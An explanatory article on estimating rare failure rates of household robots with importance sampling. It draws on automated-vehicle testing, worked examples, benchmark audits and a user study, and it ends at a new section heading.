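# Importance sampling for household robots and the missing distribution of household scenes

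## Failure rates and the record of situations they depend on

A household robot's failure rate is the share of its attempts at chores, such as clearing a table or loading a dishwasher, that go wrong. The rate of failures that hurt people has to be very small, which makes it hard to measure. In importance sampling, a statistical method for this problem, testers deliberately stage unusual situations so that failures happen often enough to count, then reweight the results by how often those situations actually occur. Researchers have used it on automated cars for about a decade, taking the frequencies from recorded traffic, but nobody has a comparable record of homes.

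A robot wiping the worktop beside a hob may knock off a pan of hot water. How often this happens depends partly on the robot's policy, the program (usually a trained neural network) that turns what the robot senses into movements. Some policies will hit a protruding pan handle once in a hundred tries, others once in ten thousand. It also depends on how often the people who live there leave a handle protruding.

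To write this down takes a few terms. A scene is the state of the room when a task starts: layout, furniture, objects and their positions, lighting. A situation is a scene together with what people, animals and objects do during the task, and an episode is one attempt by the robot at one task. The probability of failure in an episode is then

$$P(F) = \sum_{x} p(x)\,P(F \mid x)$$

where F is the failure (the pan falls), x runs over all the situations the robot might meet, P(F | x) is the conditional failure rate, meaning how often the policy fails in situation x, and p(x) is the probability of meeting situation x. The probabilities p(x) together form the base distribution. Some papers call it the nominal distribution, and in driving research it usually goes by "naturalistic". Real situations vary continuously, so in practice the sum becomes an average over situations drawn from p. Liu, Wang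 and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, define the crash rate of an automated car in exactly this form.

Some invented numbers for the pan:

| Situation | p(x) | P(F \| x) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handle turned inward | 0.949 | 0.0001 | 0.000095 |
| Handle over the edge | 0.050 | 0.01 | 0.0005 |
| Handle over the edge, person reaching across | 0.001 | 0.2 | 0.0002 |

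The products add up to about 0.0008, or 8 spilled pans in 10,000 episodes. In a home where the cook leaves the handle out half the time, with everything else unchanged, the same policy would spill about 52 pans in 10,000 episodes, more than six times as many. Failures in ordinary situations can matter too. If the conditional failure rate in the first row, the ordinary case, were 1 in 1,000 instead of 1 in 10,000, that row would contribute more spills than the other two together. Similarly, Liu and colleagues cite a study in which over 90% of automated-vehicle crashes happened without unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand.

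In *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020) separate three tasks: finding any situation that makes a system fail, finding the most likely such situation, and estimating the probability of failure. The first needs no p(x), so a tester who only wants to learn that a protruding handle is a problem can search freely. The other two need a probability model of the environment, which Corso and colleagues say can come from data or expert knowledge. For cars it has mostly come from data.

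The base distribution is whatever distribution the tester puts into the formula. The deployment distribution is how often each situation occurs where people use the robot. A computed failure rate describes the robot in use only as far as the base distribution resembles the deployment distribution, and a tester can run millions of episodes without learning anything about how closely the two match.

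### Why plain testing runs out of episodes

The direct way to estimate P(F) is Monte Carlo testing: draw situations at random from p, run one episode in each, and divide the number of failures by the number of episodes. The estimate is unbiased, and it needs no cleverness about which situations are dangerous. Its weakness is precision when failures are rare. Zhao, Lam and colleagues (2016), in *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Safety in Lane Change Scenarios*, give the number of tests it takes as

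$$n \ge \frac{z^2}{\beta^2}\cdot\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}$$

where γ is the failure probability, β is the relative error the tester will tolerate, and z depends on the confidence level (1.96 for 95%). As γ shrinks, n grows in inverse proportion. To pin down the invented pan rate of 8 in 10,000 to within 20%, at 95% confidence, takes about 120,000 episodes. At a minute each, a single robot would need some twelve weeks without a pause. A failure that occurs once in a million episodes would take 96 million of them, more than 180 years at the same pace. In both cases the tester is waiting for about 96 failures, since nearly all the information about a rare event comes from the occasions when it happens.

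Developers also change the policy while they test it. Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2017) complain in *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Using Piecewise Mixture Models* that Google and Tesla updated their software during road testing, so the newest version had not driven the miles the companies claimed for it. Simulation makes each episode easier to run, but failures remain just as rare.

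Importance sampling draws test situations from a different distribution, the proposal distribution, in which failures are common. It then weights each failure by the probability of the situation under the base distribution, p(x), divided by its probability under the proposal. A tester who does not know how often handles protrude does not know p(x) and so cannot compute the weight. Plain Monte Carlo also depends on the base distribution, though less visibly, because someone has to decide what counts as drawing a kitchen at random.

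### The record that driving has

According to Zhao and colleagues' lane-change paper, American drivers in 2013 had one police-reported crash per 530,000 miles and one fatal crash per 99 million miles. The paper is the clearest early example of testers using recorded driving behaviour to avoid driving the distances needed to encounter such rare events. It covers cases where a car cuts into the lane ahead of an automated vehicle and leaves too little room.

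The record came from the Safety Pilot Model Deployment, a University of Michigan programme that logged the everyday driving of 2,842 equipped vehicles in Ann Arbor for more than two years. By April 2015 it had logged 34.9 million miles. Ninety-eight of the cars carried sensors that measured the distance to a vehicle moving into their lane. The researchers extracted 403,581 lane changes from these cars' data and kept the 173,692 in which the gap was closing. Because the cars also logged their mileage, the researchers knew that a closing lane change occurred once per 7.64 miles.

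They then reduced each lane change to three numbers: the speed of the car cutting in, the gap, and the time to collision, which is the gap divided by the closing speed. They drew speeds directly from the recorded histogram. They modelled the reciprocals of the other two, so that the dangerous short gaps and short times fell in the tail of a distribution. After comparing 17 standard families of distributions, they chose a Pareto for the reciprocal of the gap and an exponential, with a mean that depends on speed, for the reciprocal of the time to collision. Sampling from these distributions produces new lane changes in roughly the proportions seen in Ann Arbor, which gives a base distribution for this one manoeuvre.

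The vehicle under test was a model with adaptive cruise control and an emergency-braking rule that the researchers based on a 2011 Volvo V60. They caution that it may not represent the production system well. They searched for a good proposal distribution with the cross-entropy method, which uses the failures from one batch of simulated lane changes to adjust the distribution for the next. When the target was a conflict, in which the automated car came too close to the other vehicle, the search produced shorter gaps. For crashes, it mainly shifted the time to collision, which triggers the emergency brake.

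Zhao and colleagues stopped each estimate when its relative error fell below 20% at 80% confidence, and compared the miles of driving that the two methods implied:

| Event | Miles, natural frequencies | Miles, accelerated | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict | 45,300 | 16.4 | 2,770 |
| Crash | 47.1 million | 4,020 | 11,700 |
| Injury | 47.0 million | 2,530 | 18,600 |

The paper's reported speedup of 2,000 to 20,000 times combines two savings. For conflicts, importance sampling cut the number of simulated lane changes from about 5,900 to 364, a factor of 16. The remaining factor of about 170 comes from skipping the uneventful miles between lane changes. A household tester who starts every episode when the robot begins its task has already skipped the uneventful hours, and can expect only the saving from importance sampling, which should grow as the failure gets rarer.

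Zhao and colleagues also ran plain Monte Carlo simulations as a check, and the conflict rates from the two methods converged. Both methods relied on the same fitted curves, so the agreement confirms the reweighting but does not show whether the curves match real driving.

A lane change in this model is a single random draw, after which the other car holds its speed. In a follow-up paper, *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles in Car-Following Maneuvers*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2016) modelled a lead driver who keeps changing speed. They fitted their model to 163,332 recorded stretches of one car following another. The lead car's next acceleration depends on its present speed and acceleration plus a random term, which they skewed at each step. They reported tests 300 to 100,000 times shorter. This kind of model is closer to what a kitchen robot's tests need, because a person reaches,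 pauses and turns round while the robot works.

Later work extended the idea from single manoeuvres to whole traffic streams. *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment* (Feng, Yan and colleagues, 2021) simulated traffic that behaved as recorded except for occasional hostile manoeuvres, which reduced the test miles needed without biasing the estimate. *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2023) trained the background cars to choose when to make those manoeuvres, using only the safety-critical fraction of the training data. On a two-lane highway with 400-metre drives, this method reached the required precision after about 91,000 tests on average, compared with 190 million at natural frequencies. Crashes rose from about 1 in 6 million tests to 1 in 300. Across the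 settings tested, the method sped up evaluation by a factor of 1,000 to 100,000.

Liu, Feng and others have since turned the method into a proposed third-party safety test. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies it to Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, in a simulated copy of the university's test town. The estimated crash rate was 3.01 per 1,000 miles, roughly a thousand times that of an average human driver.

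Even this record has little data on the rare events that matter most. Near-crashes are a small fraction of the 400,000 lane changes, and Huang and colleagues warn that fitting one curve to all the data lets ordinary driving dominate the fit, so the error in the rare part can be large. They split the data and fit each piece separately, which helps the curve follow the existing tail data but does not add more. Feng and colleagues reason that because their simulated traffic comes entirely from naturalistic data, results in it can represent real-world safety. The researchers behind the 2026 work are more cautious, acknowledging in Part I that traffic built from driving data may not reproduce real crash frequencies because the data contain so few crashes. They therefore add a model of human error. Each simulated driver has some probability of overlooking a neighbouring vehicle for a while, and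 the researchers adjust the probabilities of the different errors until the simulated crash types match crash statistics.

The simulation produced 2.93 crashes per million miles, close to the 3.00 in Michigan's records for 2016 to 2021. This match is weaker evidence than an untuned prediction would be, because the researchers had tuned the model to crash statistics. But driving does have such statistics. Police count crashes and others estimate the miles driven, so researchers can check the rate of crashes that the sensors rarely recorded against an outside total.

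### What a household record would need

For a lane change, three numbers were enough. A kitchen with thirty loose objects takes 180 numbers for their positions and orientations alone, before anyone has said what the objects are. A record that could play the part of the Safety Pilot data for a household robot would have to contain at least:

- which objects are in each room, where they lie and which way they face, including the half-open drawer and the pan with its handle out;
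- how cluttered the surfaces are, and which things people leave close together or on top of one another;
- the fixtures: the height of the worktop, the kind of hob, which way the doors open, what the floor is made of;
- the lighting, by hour and season;
- the tasks that people ask for, and when, since a request to wipe the hob while dinner is cooking is a different test from the same request at midnight;
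- what adults, children and pets do during the task, second by second, and how that depends on what the robot is doing.

A record of household scenes would also need a denominator, as mileage is for driving. A thousand photographs of protruding handles show that handles sometimes protrude, but not how often. Estimating p(x), the probability of such a scene, requires knowing how many kitchens the photographer looked into and at how many moments.

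Scans and videos of homes supply parts of this record, and robots already working in homes may supply more, but no dataset combines these parts with their frequencies at anything like the scale of the driving data. Privacy is the most obvious reason. The University of Michigan's traffic simulations use data from privacy-preserving sensors at public intersections in Ann Arbor and Detroit. According to CCAT's *Nature Publication on simulated vehicles that reduce cost and time* (2023), these sensors classify each road user and measure its speed and direction. The same equipment over a hob would record what a family eats, who visits, which medicines are on the shelf and how the parents speak to the children. Visitors and young children are in no position to agree to that, and the households that do agree may well be tidier than the rest, or may tidy up because they are being recorded.

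Roads are also far more alike than homes. Lane markings, traffic law and vehicle design limit drivers to a few manoeuvres, so Zhao and colleagues could pool hundreds of thousands of lane changes by different drivers and treat them as samples of the same kind of event. In a home, no rule fixes where a pan goes or which side of the kitchen to walk on. Outsiders cannot see household layouts, and because each household arranges its own, a year of perfect data from one kitchen is poor evidence about the kitchen next door.

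It is also unclear who would record household scenes. Researchers could record traffic before automated cars existed by fitting sensors to a few of the many cars people already drove. Household robots with arms are still rare, and robot vacuum cleaners are common but their sensors capture mostly floor. Hospitals count burns and falls, and those counts might one day provide an outside total, as crash statistics do for driving. That would require a decent estimate of how often people cook or climb stairs, and most burns are unrelated to the position of a pan on the hob when a robot passes.

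Industrial robots largely avoid the problem because an engineer decides what situations they meet. In a conventional factory cell, a fixture holds each part in a known position, the lighting stays the same, the task repeats, and a fence or a light curtain stops the machine when a person comes near. The base distribution is narrow by design, and the plant can measure the remaining variation by logging cycles, jams and stops. Those logs usually belong to the manufacturer, which has little reason to publish them, and they describe one cell with its own parts and tooling. A firm with a good record of its welding line could estimate how often a part arrives two millimetres out of place on that line, but it would learn almost nothing about another firm's warehouse, let alone a kitchen.

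## Deciding what the failure rate is a rate of

Suppose a manufacturer reports that its kitchen robot fails once in 10,000 episodes. A household that gives it 20 tasks a day runs 7,300 episodes a year and can expect about 0.73 failures. If failures are independent, the chance of at least one in the first year is about 52%. Across 10,000 such homes, the robots fail about 20 times a day. A family choosing a robot will want the yearly figure, and a company staffing a helpline will want the daily total. Both depend on the 20 tasks a day, which is a guess about how people will use the robot.

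An hourly failure rate should specify whether it counts operating hours or calendar hours. If each task takes six minutes, the robot works two hours a day and fails once per 1,000 operating hours, or once per 12,000 calendar hours. A robot that took twelve minutes over each task and failed just as often per task would have half the failure rate per operating hour, but the household would see as many failures for the same number of tasks. An hourly rate suits dangers that grow with time, such as someone tripping over the robot, while a rate per episode suits dangers tied to an act, such as gripping a glass.

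The tester also has to decide where an episode starts and stops. Loading 30 items into a dishwasher could be one episode or 30, and a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 per item is about 30 in 10,000 per load. The tester must also decide how to count refusals. Unless they count as failures, a robot that refuses to start when the worktop is crowded will have a lower failure rate per episode but load fewer dishes.

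The population of homes and tasks matters as much as the unit. Suppose one home runs 30 episodes a day with a failure rate of 1 in 100,000, and another runs 10 a day with a rate of 4 in 10,000. The average over the two homes is about 2 in 10,000. The average over their episodes is about half that, because the safer home uses its robot more. An average also doesn't show how failures are distributed among homes. The 20 failures a day across 10,000 homes could mean 0.73 a year in every home, or 7.3 a year in 1,000 homes and none in the rest, so the variation between homes needs a separate estimate.

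### Failing at the task and doing harm

Most families would accept the 0.73 failures a year if they were socks left on the floor, but nobody should sell the robot if they are scalds. Robot researchers mostly publish the task success rate, the share of attempts in which the robot completed the task, and that number combines very different events.

*RoboColosseum* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested robot policies on real robots in offices, homes, food courts and factories. In one part of the study, each policy got 25 trials per task. Evaluators could stop a trial that risked damage, and a stopped trial counted as a failure. If they abandoned a task for safety reasons, the trials they never ran also scored zero. LingBot-VLA v2 has a 0% success rate both on a drawer task that evaluators abandoned after one trial and on putting a marker in a holder, which it failed all 25 times. A successful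 trial can also cause harm, since a robot that wipes the hob clean but tips a pan onto someone's arm has still completed its task.

Nguyen, Ghani and colleagues (2026), in *Failing Gracefully*, look at what a failure does to its surroundings. They define the impact of a failure as the probability of a harmful contact, given that the robot has failed, multiplied by the severity of that contact. For one situation x it comes to

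$$I(x) = \sum_{i,j} P(i,j \mid F, x)\,S(i,j)$$

where j runs over the parts that can do damage (the robot's body, the object it carries and that object's contents), i runs over the people, pets and things nearby, and S(i, j) is the severity if j strikes i. The researchers leave out the probability of failure on purpose, because they assume that some failures are inevitable and ask how to make them less costly. A robot carrying hot water down a hallway, for example, could hold the bottle on the side away from a person.

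The FailBench simulator can inject faults such as a dead joint or a weak grip, but the paper's experiment covers only dropped objects. A robot arm moved an object along four alternative paths over a table. The researchers assigned a severity of 10 to some objects on the table and 2 to others, then predicted the impact of a drop from how far the carried object overlapped the others when viewed from above. They simulated each path 60 times with a 25% chance of a drop. The paths with the lowest and highest predicted impact also had the lowest and highest observed impact. The other two had nearly equal predictions, 0.35 and 0.36, but their observed values were 3.33 and 0.4. With only about 15 drops per path, some of that gap could be chance. The researchers take it as a sign that their contact model needs work.

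A household's harm rate depends on how often each situation occurs, how often the policy fails in it, and what the failure then does. In the earlier pan example, suppose that a falling pan burns someone only when a person is reaching across, and then half the time. The 8 spills in 10,000 episodes become 1 burn in 10,000. If people reach across in 2 episodes per 1,000 instead of 1, spills rise by about a quarter and burns double. The harm rate depends more than the spill rate on the frequency of the rarest situation, which is the hardest to know. It also depends on how one counts harms of different sizes, which safety standards handle by sorting them into severity classes.

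### What a published number can mean

Even with the unit, the population and the event settled, "8 in 10,000" can make several different claims.

| Reading | What it claims | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Real-world frequency | About 8 in 10,000 episodes in homes end in a spill | The base distribution matches the deployment distribution; the policy behaves in tests as it does in homes; the tester saw enough failures |
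| Degree of belief | Anyone who accepts the stated p(x) should expect 8 in 10,000 | The tester has written p(x) down, and somebody really holds it |
| Benchmark score | The policy failed this often on this set of tests | The tester followed the benchmark's rules and reported the number of trials |
| Ranking | This policy fails less often than that one | The order is the same in homes as in the tests, and the gap exceeds the noise |
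| Upper bound | The rate in homes is no higher than 8 in 10,000 | The deployment distribution is among those the bound allows for |

Nobody can yet check the first reading against an outside count of spilled pans, as researchers can with car crashes. The second reading claims less, but it is legitimate. Under it, two testers who disagree about how often handles protrude can report 8 and 52 spills in 10,000 for the same robot without either making an arithmetic mistake. To use either figure, a reader needs to know which belief about handles went into it.

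A benchmark score is the easiest success rate to establish, but readers routinely assume it applies beyond the benchmark's own test scenes. *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?* (Jiang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) audited five popular simulated benchmarks. In one of them, CALVIN, each test is a chain of five tasks with blocks on a table. The blocks' starting positions vary during training but are fixed in the official test. When the researchers drew the test positions from the training range instead, the share of chains in which a policy called X-VLA completed all five tasks fell from 71% to 46%. On another benchmark, LIBERO, they drew new starting states from the benchmark's own generator, and success rates changed by less than one percentage point. This shows only that the original sample was large enough, since the new states came from the same distribution. The CALVIN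 result shows how much a score can change when the distribution does, even within the range the policy trained on.

The number of trials also limits how low a failure rate a test can establish. A policy that succeeds in 25 out of 25 trials could still have a failure rate of up to 11%, at 95% confidence, in the situations the tester sampled from. Getting that bound below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 episodes without a failure. These bounds don't include uncertainty about the distribution itself.

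### Ranking two policies without real frequencies

Developers often care less about the failure rate than about which of two policies to ship, and many researchers think they can decide that without a realistic distribution of scenes. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) traces one form of this idea, that a good simulator should preserve the relative performance of policies, to SIMPLER, a method for testing real-world policies in simulation. *CLIFT* (2026) tests every version of a humanoid robot's policy from the same fixed set of starting layouts, so that a difference in success rates reflects the policy and not easier layouts. This is sound experimental practice, and it works with any set of layouts.

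There is evidence that simulators can rank policies correctly even when their success rates are wrong. In *YUBI-Real2Sim* (2026), simulation picked the better of two policies in eight of nine comparisons, although its success rates were off by 31 percentage points on average. In the ninth, the policies succeeded 40% and 35% of the time on the real robot, so choosing the wrong one would have made little difference. *SimFoundry* (2026) uses a measure, mean maximum rank violation, that gives little weight to swapping policies this close. For each policy, it takes the largest real-world performance gap to any policy that the simulator ranked on the wrong side of it, then averages these gaps.

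*RoboWorld* (2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.97 between eight policies' results in a learned simulator and their places on RoboArena, a leaderboard of real-robot tests. The simulated episodes began from the same scenes as the real ones, so the correlation shows that the simulator imitates those scenes well, but not whether the policies would rank the same way in other scenes. In *AnyRank* (2026), which also used RoboArena policies, preliminary tests correlated strongly with real progress when one particular policy was included, but they predicted the order of the others poorly.

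The arithmetic shows when the order is safe. The difference between the failure rates of policies A and B is

$$P_A(F) - P_B(F) = \sum_x p(x)\,[P_A(F \mid x) - P_B(F \mid x)]$$

If A fails less often than B in every situation, A has the lower overall failure rate whatever the distribution of situations, p. If each policy is better in some situations, the better policy overall depends on p. In an invented example, A and B are policies for wiping the hob. With the pan handle turned inward, A spills 1 pan per 10,000 episodes and B spills 5. With the handle over the edge, A spills 200 per 10,000 episodes and B spills 50.

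| Share of episodes with the handle over the edge | A, spills per 10,000 | B, spills per 10,000 | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.99 | 5.45 | A |
| 5% | 10.95 | 7.25 | B |
| 50% | 100.5 | 27.5 | B |

The order of A and B flips at a share of about 2.6%. The last row shows the result a tester would get by staging both situations equally often and forgetting to reweight. That tester would recommend B to everyone, including the careful cooks in the first row, who would have nearly twice as many spills with B as with A. A tester choosing between A and B only needs to know whether the share is above or below 2.6%, which is much easier to find out than the exact share.

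Which of two real policies performs better can depend on the mix of chores. In the RoboColosseum tests on a Franka arm, a standard research robot, LingBot-VLA v2 opened a drawer in all 25 trials but never got a marker into its holder. Another policy, MolmoAct2, never opened the drawer but put the marker in its holder 88% of the time. Both had learned each task from the same 100 demonstrations. If these were the only two chores, LingBot-VLA v2 would be the better choice for any household where drawers made up more than about 47% of requests.

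Changing the test sites has a more mixed effect on policy rankings than changing the tasks. Nguyen, Wang and colleagues repeatedly split their test sites into two halves and ranked the policies separately on each. On two of the robots, about 85% of policy pairs kept the same order in both halves. On the third, a cheap arm called the SO-101, 59% did, where chance would give 50%. They also compared rankings from open-ended tests with rankings after training on specific tasks, and only 3 to 6 of 10 pairs kept their order, depending on the robot. The starting versions of the policies and the scoring also differed between these two sets of tests, so the change in tasks explains only an unknown part of the reordering.

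The gap between two policies can also shrink without reversing. *MolmoSpaces* (2026) compares two general-purpose policies, π0 and π0.5, on picking up objects in simulation. They were within 1% of each other when the instructions used verbs common in a large set of robot training data, and 14% apart otherwise. In the benchmark audit, X-VLA led another policy by 15 points on the official version of a block-stacking test and by 4 points when the blocks started on top of other blocks. Small leads may also be noise. On LIBERO, Jiang and colleagues could prove from the published scores that a new record was statistically significant in only 19.8% of cases.

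Comparing policies doesn't require realistic frequencies if one policy does better in every situation, but testers can find that out only by reporting results for each situation. These results are also useful when no policy is better in every situation, because readers can weight them by how often each situation occurs in their own kitchens. A ranking still doesn't show whether the better policy is good enough to use in a home.

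### How people read a success rate at home

Sheidlower, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Users Understand Robot Foundation Model Performance through Task Success Rates*, studied how people without robotics training use these numbers to decide whether to give a robot a chore. They recruited 112 people online, excluded 11, and had each of the others judge 16 tasks, nearly all kitchen chores, taken from published tests of three robot systems. Before each task, participants saw some combination of a success rate described as the robot's own estimate, a description of how the robot might fail, and the success rate and failure description from real trials of a similar task. The supposed estimates were real test results. Participants rated their confidence and their comfort with the robot doing the task in their own home, then watched a video of a success or a failure, with the chance of seeing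 a success set to the task's real success rate.

Higher success rates made people more comfortable. Descriptions of failures did not, although 63% of participants found descriptions of estimated failures useful and 71% found descriptions of real ones useful. In free-text answers, people also asked how bad a failure could be and whether the robot could recover from it. A smaller group of 14, who watched a real robot shelve soup cans in a university lobby, had more personal worries, such as a can landing on a ceramic floor.

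Participants' predictions improved only when they were given the robot's estimated success rate, and even then they were right just 61.9% of the time. The tasks succeeded 66% of the time on average, so always predicting success would have been slightly more accurate. This comparison is a little harsh, because the researchers inferred the predictions from confidence ratings and counted "neutral" as predicting failure. When participants were most confident, the average estimated success rate was only about 76%, which would mean roughly five failures a day for a robot doing 20 tasks.

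The success rates were also less certain than they looked. Most came from 5 to 12 trials, and 4 successes in 5 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 38% to 96%. The rates also counted all failures the same way. Lifting an orange out of a bowl and moving a pot from the stove to the sink both had a success rate of 80%, but a failed lift left the orange in the bowl, while in a failed attempt to move the pot, the robot could push it around on the stove and towards the edge.

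One participant said that an estimate below 70% "felt iffy". If owners act on thresholds like that, publishing a rate will change which chores they give the robot, and so change the deployment distribution that the rate was supposed to describe.

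## Computing a rare failure rate with importance sampling

Suppose a tester has settled those questions for one chore, picking up a mug that stands beside the sink. The robot fails if it knocks the mug over. The tester believes that the mug's sideways offset from its usual spot follows a normal distribution with mean zero and a standard deviation of 2 cm. In units of 2 cm, the offset follows the standard normal distribution, which serves as the base distribution p. The policy always fails when the offset is greater than 4, meaning the mug is more than 8 cm to the right of its usual spot, and otherwise always succeeds.

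The failure rate is the area under the normal curve beyond 4, about 3.2 in 100,000. A real tester does not know where the policy starts to fail, so must estimate the rate by running episodes. To get a standard error of 10% of the rate, plain Monte Carlo testing needs about 3.2 million episodes, of which about 100 will fail.

### Weighting the failures

In importance sampling, the tester draws the offsets from a proposal distribution q and computes

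$$\hat P(F) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} w(x_i)\,f_i, \qquad w(x) = \frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$$

where f_i is 1 if run i failed and 0 if it succeeded, and w(x) is the importance weight. The estimator is unbiased, meaning that its average over many repetitions of the whole test equals the true rate. To see why, take the average of one weighted run over all the situations that q might produce:

$$\sum_x q(x)\,\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,P(F \mid x) = \sum_x p(x)\,P(F \mid x) = P(F)$$

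The proposal cancels, so the tester can choose it for convenience. For the mug, a natural choice is a normal curve of the same width centred at 4. About half the runs then fail, and the weight works out as e^(8−4x). A failure at an offset of 4 adds 0.00034 to the sum, and a failure at 5 adds only 0.000006, because offsets that large are much rarer at a real sink. The variance of one weighted run, relative to the square of the rate, is

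$$\frac{e^{16}\,P(Z>8)}{P(F)^2} - 1 \approx 4.5$$

where Z is a standard normal variable. Dividing by 0.1² gives about 450 runs for a 10% standard error, some 7,000 times fewer than plain Monte Carlo needs.

The cancellation works only if q(x) is above zero wherever a failure could happen, that is, wherever p(x)P(F | x) is above zero. This is the support condition. A proposal can meet it and still miss half the failures in practice. Suppose the policy also knocks the mug over when it stands more than 4 units to the left, so that the true rate doubles to 6.3 in 100,000. The curve centred at 4 is above zero at −4, but the tester would need more than 10¹⁵ runs to draw one offset that far left, and its weight would be at least 26 billion. The estimate from 450 runs will look precise but will be half the true rate. Centring half of the runs at 4 and half at −4, and computing the weights from the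 mixture, brings the number of runs needed back to about 450.

Corso, Kim and colleagues (2022) had this problem in *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation*, where a controller has to balance a simulated pendulum while random torques push it. The pendulum can fall to either side. With one normal proposal, their method underestimated the failure rate by 51% on average. With two, each proposal could specialise in one side, and the average underestimate fell to 4%.

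The best possible proposal draws only situations in which the policy fails, in proportion to how often they really occur:

$$q^*(x) = \frac{p(x)}{P(F)} \quad \text{where the policy fails, and } 0 \text{ elsewhere}$$

Every run would then fail with a weight of exactly P(F), so a single run would give the failure rate with no error. Testers can't build this zero-variance proposal without already knowing the failure rate they are trying to find, but they can aim for something close to it.

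It also assumes that the situation alone decides the outcome. If the policy sometimes fails and sometimes succeeds in the same situation, the best proposal draws each situation in proportion to p(x)√P(F | x), and the reduction in runs can be much smaller. In the earlier invented hob example, where a pan spills in about 8 episodes out of 10,000, the best proposal still spends 64% of its tests on the ordinary kitchen with the handle turned inward. It needs about 35,000 runs for a 10% standard error, against 126,000 for plain Monte Carlo, which is less than a fourfold reduction. A tester who spent only 5% of the runs on the inward handle, expecting failures to occur elsewhere, would need more than twice as many runs as plain Monte Carlo. Household policies do fail at random in ordinary scenes, so the mug's factor of 7,000 is close to a best case.

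### Searching for a proposal

In the mug example, the tester put the proposal at 4 because they already knew where failures begin. Without that knowledge, the tester has to search for a good proposal. The cross-entropy method, which Zhao and colleagues used for lane changes, does this by adjusting the proposal in steps towards the zero-variance one. It needs a score for how close each run came to failing, such as the smallest gap between the gripper and the mug's rim.

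1. Choose a family of distributions, such as normal curves, and take the base distribution as the initial proposal.
2. Sample a batch of situations from the current proposal, run an episode in each, and record the score and the weight w(x).
3. Keep the worst fraction of the batch, say 10%. If more than 10% of the runs actually failed, keep all the failures instead.
4. Refit the proposal to the runs kept, by weighted likelihood: choose the parameters θ that maximise the sum of w(x) log q_θ(x) over those runs.
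5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the runs kept are all real failures.
6. Estimate P(F) from runs of the final proposal, using the weighted average above. Corso and colleagues also include the runs from the earlier rounds.

For the mug, with a large batch and only the centre of the curve free to move, three rounds are enough:

| Round | Centre of proposal | Cut-off for runs kept | Refitted centre |
|---|---|---|---|
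| 1 | 0 | 1.28 | 1.75 |
| 2 | 1.75 | 3.04 | 3.32 |
| 3 | 3.32 | 4 (real failures) | 4.23 |

A final proposal centred at 4.23 again needs about 450 runs. The search adds more runs, but the number is small compared with 3 million. A score is harder to find in a home. Offset works as a score for a mug, but no obvious number measures how close a robot came to putting the wrong thing in the washing machine.

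Importance sampling may also miss the less likely kinds of failure and so give a biased estimate, as Kruse, Tzikas and colleagues (2025) warn in *Enhanced Importance Sampling Through Latent Space Exploration in Normalizing Flows*. In the mug example, the first batch would contain offsets on both sides if the score counted both, but a single normal curve cannot move in both directions at once.

The proposal can also become too narrow. The failing offsets cluster just above 4, so if the method refits the width of the curve as well as its centre, the standard deviation shrinks to about 0.22. Most failures then carry a weight near 0.00003. An offset of 5.5 would almost never come up, but its weight would be about 2, some 60,000 times as large. The variance of this estimator is infinite, but a tester who happened to draw no large offsets would see a misleadingly small spread.

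The standard protection is the defensive mixture, in which the tester draws a share α of the runs from the searched-for proposal and the rest from the base distribution:

$$q_{\text{mix}}(x) = \alpha\,q(x) + (1-\alpha)\,p(x), \qquad w(x) = \frac{p(x)}{q_{\text{mix}}(x)} \le \frac{1}{1-\alpha}$$

The bound holds because the denominator is never smaller than (1−α)p(x). With α at 0.9, no weight can exceed 10, and the mug test needs about 510 runs instead of the 450 needed with the pure proposal. The cap keeps a single run from badly distorting the estimate, but it hardly helps to find failures that the search missed. About 51 of the 510 runs come from the base distribution, and the chance that any of them lands beyond −4 is roughly 1 in 600.

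Bounded weights also allow a guarantee. Weighted failures are no longer plain zeros and ones, so the usual binomial confidence limits do not apply to them. Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, derive a replacement. With probability at least 1−β,

$$P(F) \le \bar Z + \sqrt{\frac{2\hat V \ln(2/\beta)}{N}} + \frac{7\ln(2/\beta)}{3(N-1)}\cdot\frac{1}{1-\alpha}$$

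where Z̄ is the weighted estimate and V̂ is the sample variance of the weighted failures. They tried it on a simulated quadrotor that left its permitted height range in about 1.37% of runs. After a million runs, the weighted bound was 1.38% and the ordinary binomial one 1.43%.

For rarer failures, the last term dominates. In the mug test, with α at 0.9, 450 runs and 95% confidence, it is about 0.19, which is 6,000 times the failure rate. The weights of real failures in that test never exceed 0.0004. A tester who could prove this could replace the cap of 10 with 0.0004 and get a useful bound of about 5 in 100,000, but the proof would require already knowing that the policy never fails at small offsets. So the 450 runs give a good estimate, but a guarantee from testing alone would take far more runs.

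### How much the weighted runs are worth

When a few runs carry most of the weight, a weighted sample holds less information than its size suggests. The usual measure is the effective sample size,

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

which equals N when all the weights are the same and falls to 1 when a single run has all the weight.

The effective number of runs depends on which runs go into the sums. For all 450 mug runs it will usually be below 10, even though the estimated failure rate is accurate to within 10%. The few runs with the largest weights are those whose offsets lie nearest to the usual spot, and since the robot succeeds there, they add nothing to the estimate. For the roughly 225 failed runs alone, the effective number is about 82, not far from the 100 failures that plain Monte Carlo would need for the same precision. A low effective number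 for all the runs means that the tests represent ordinary situations poorly, which would be a serious warning for a policy that, like the one at the hob, sometimes fails in ordinary situations.

### When the assumed spread is wrong

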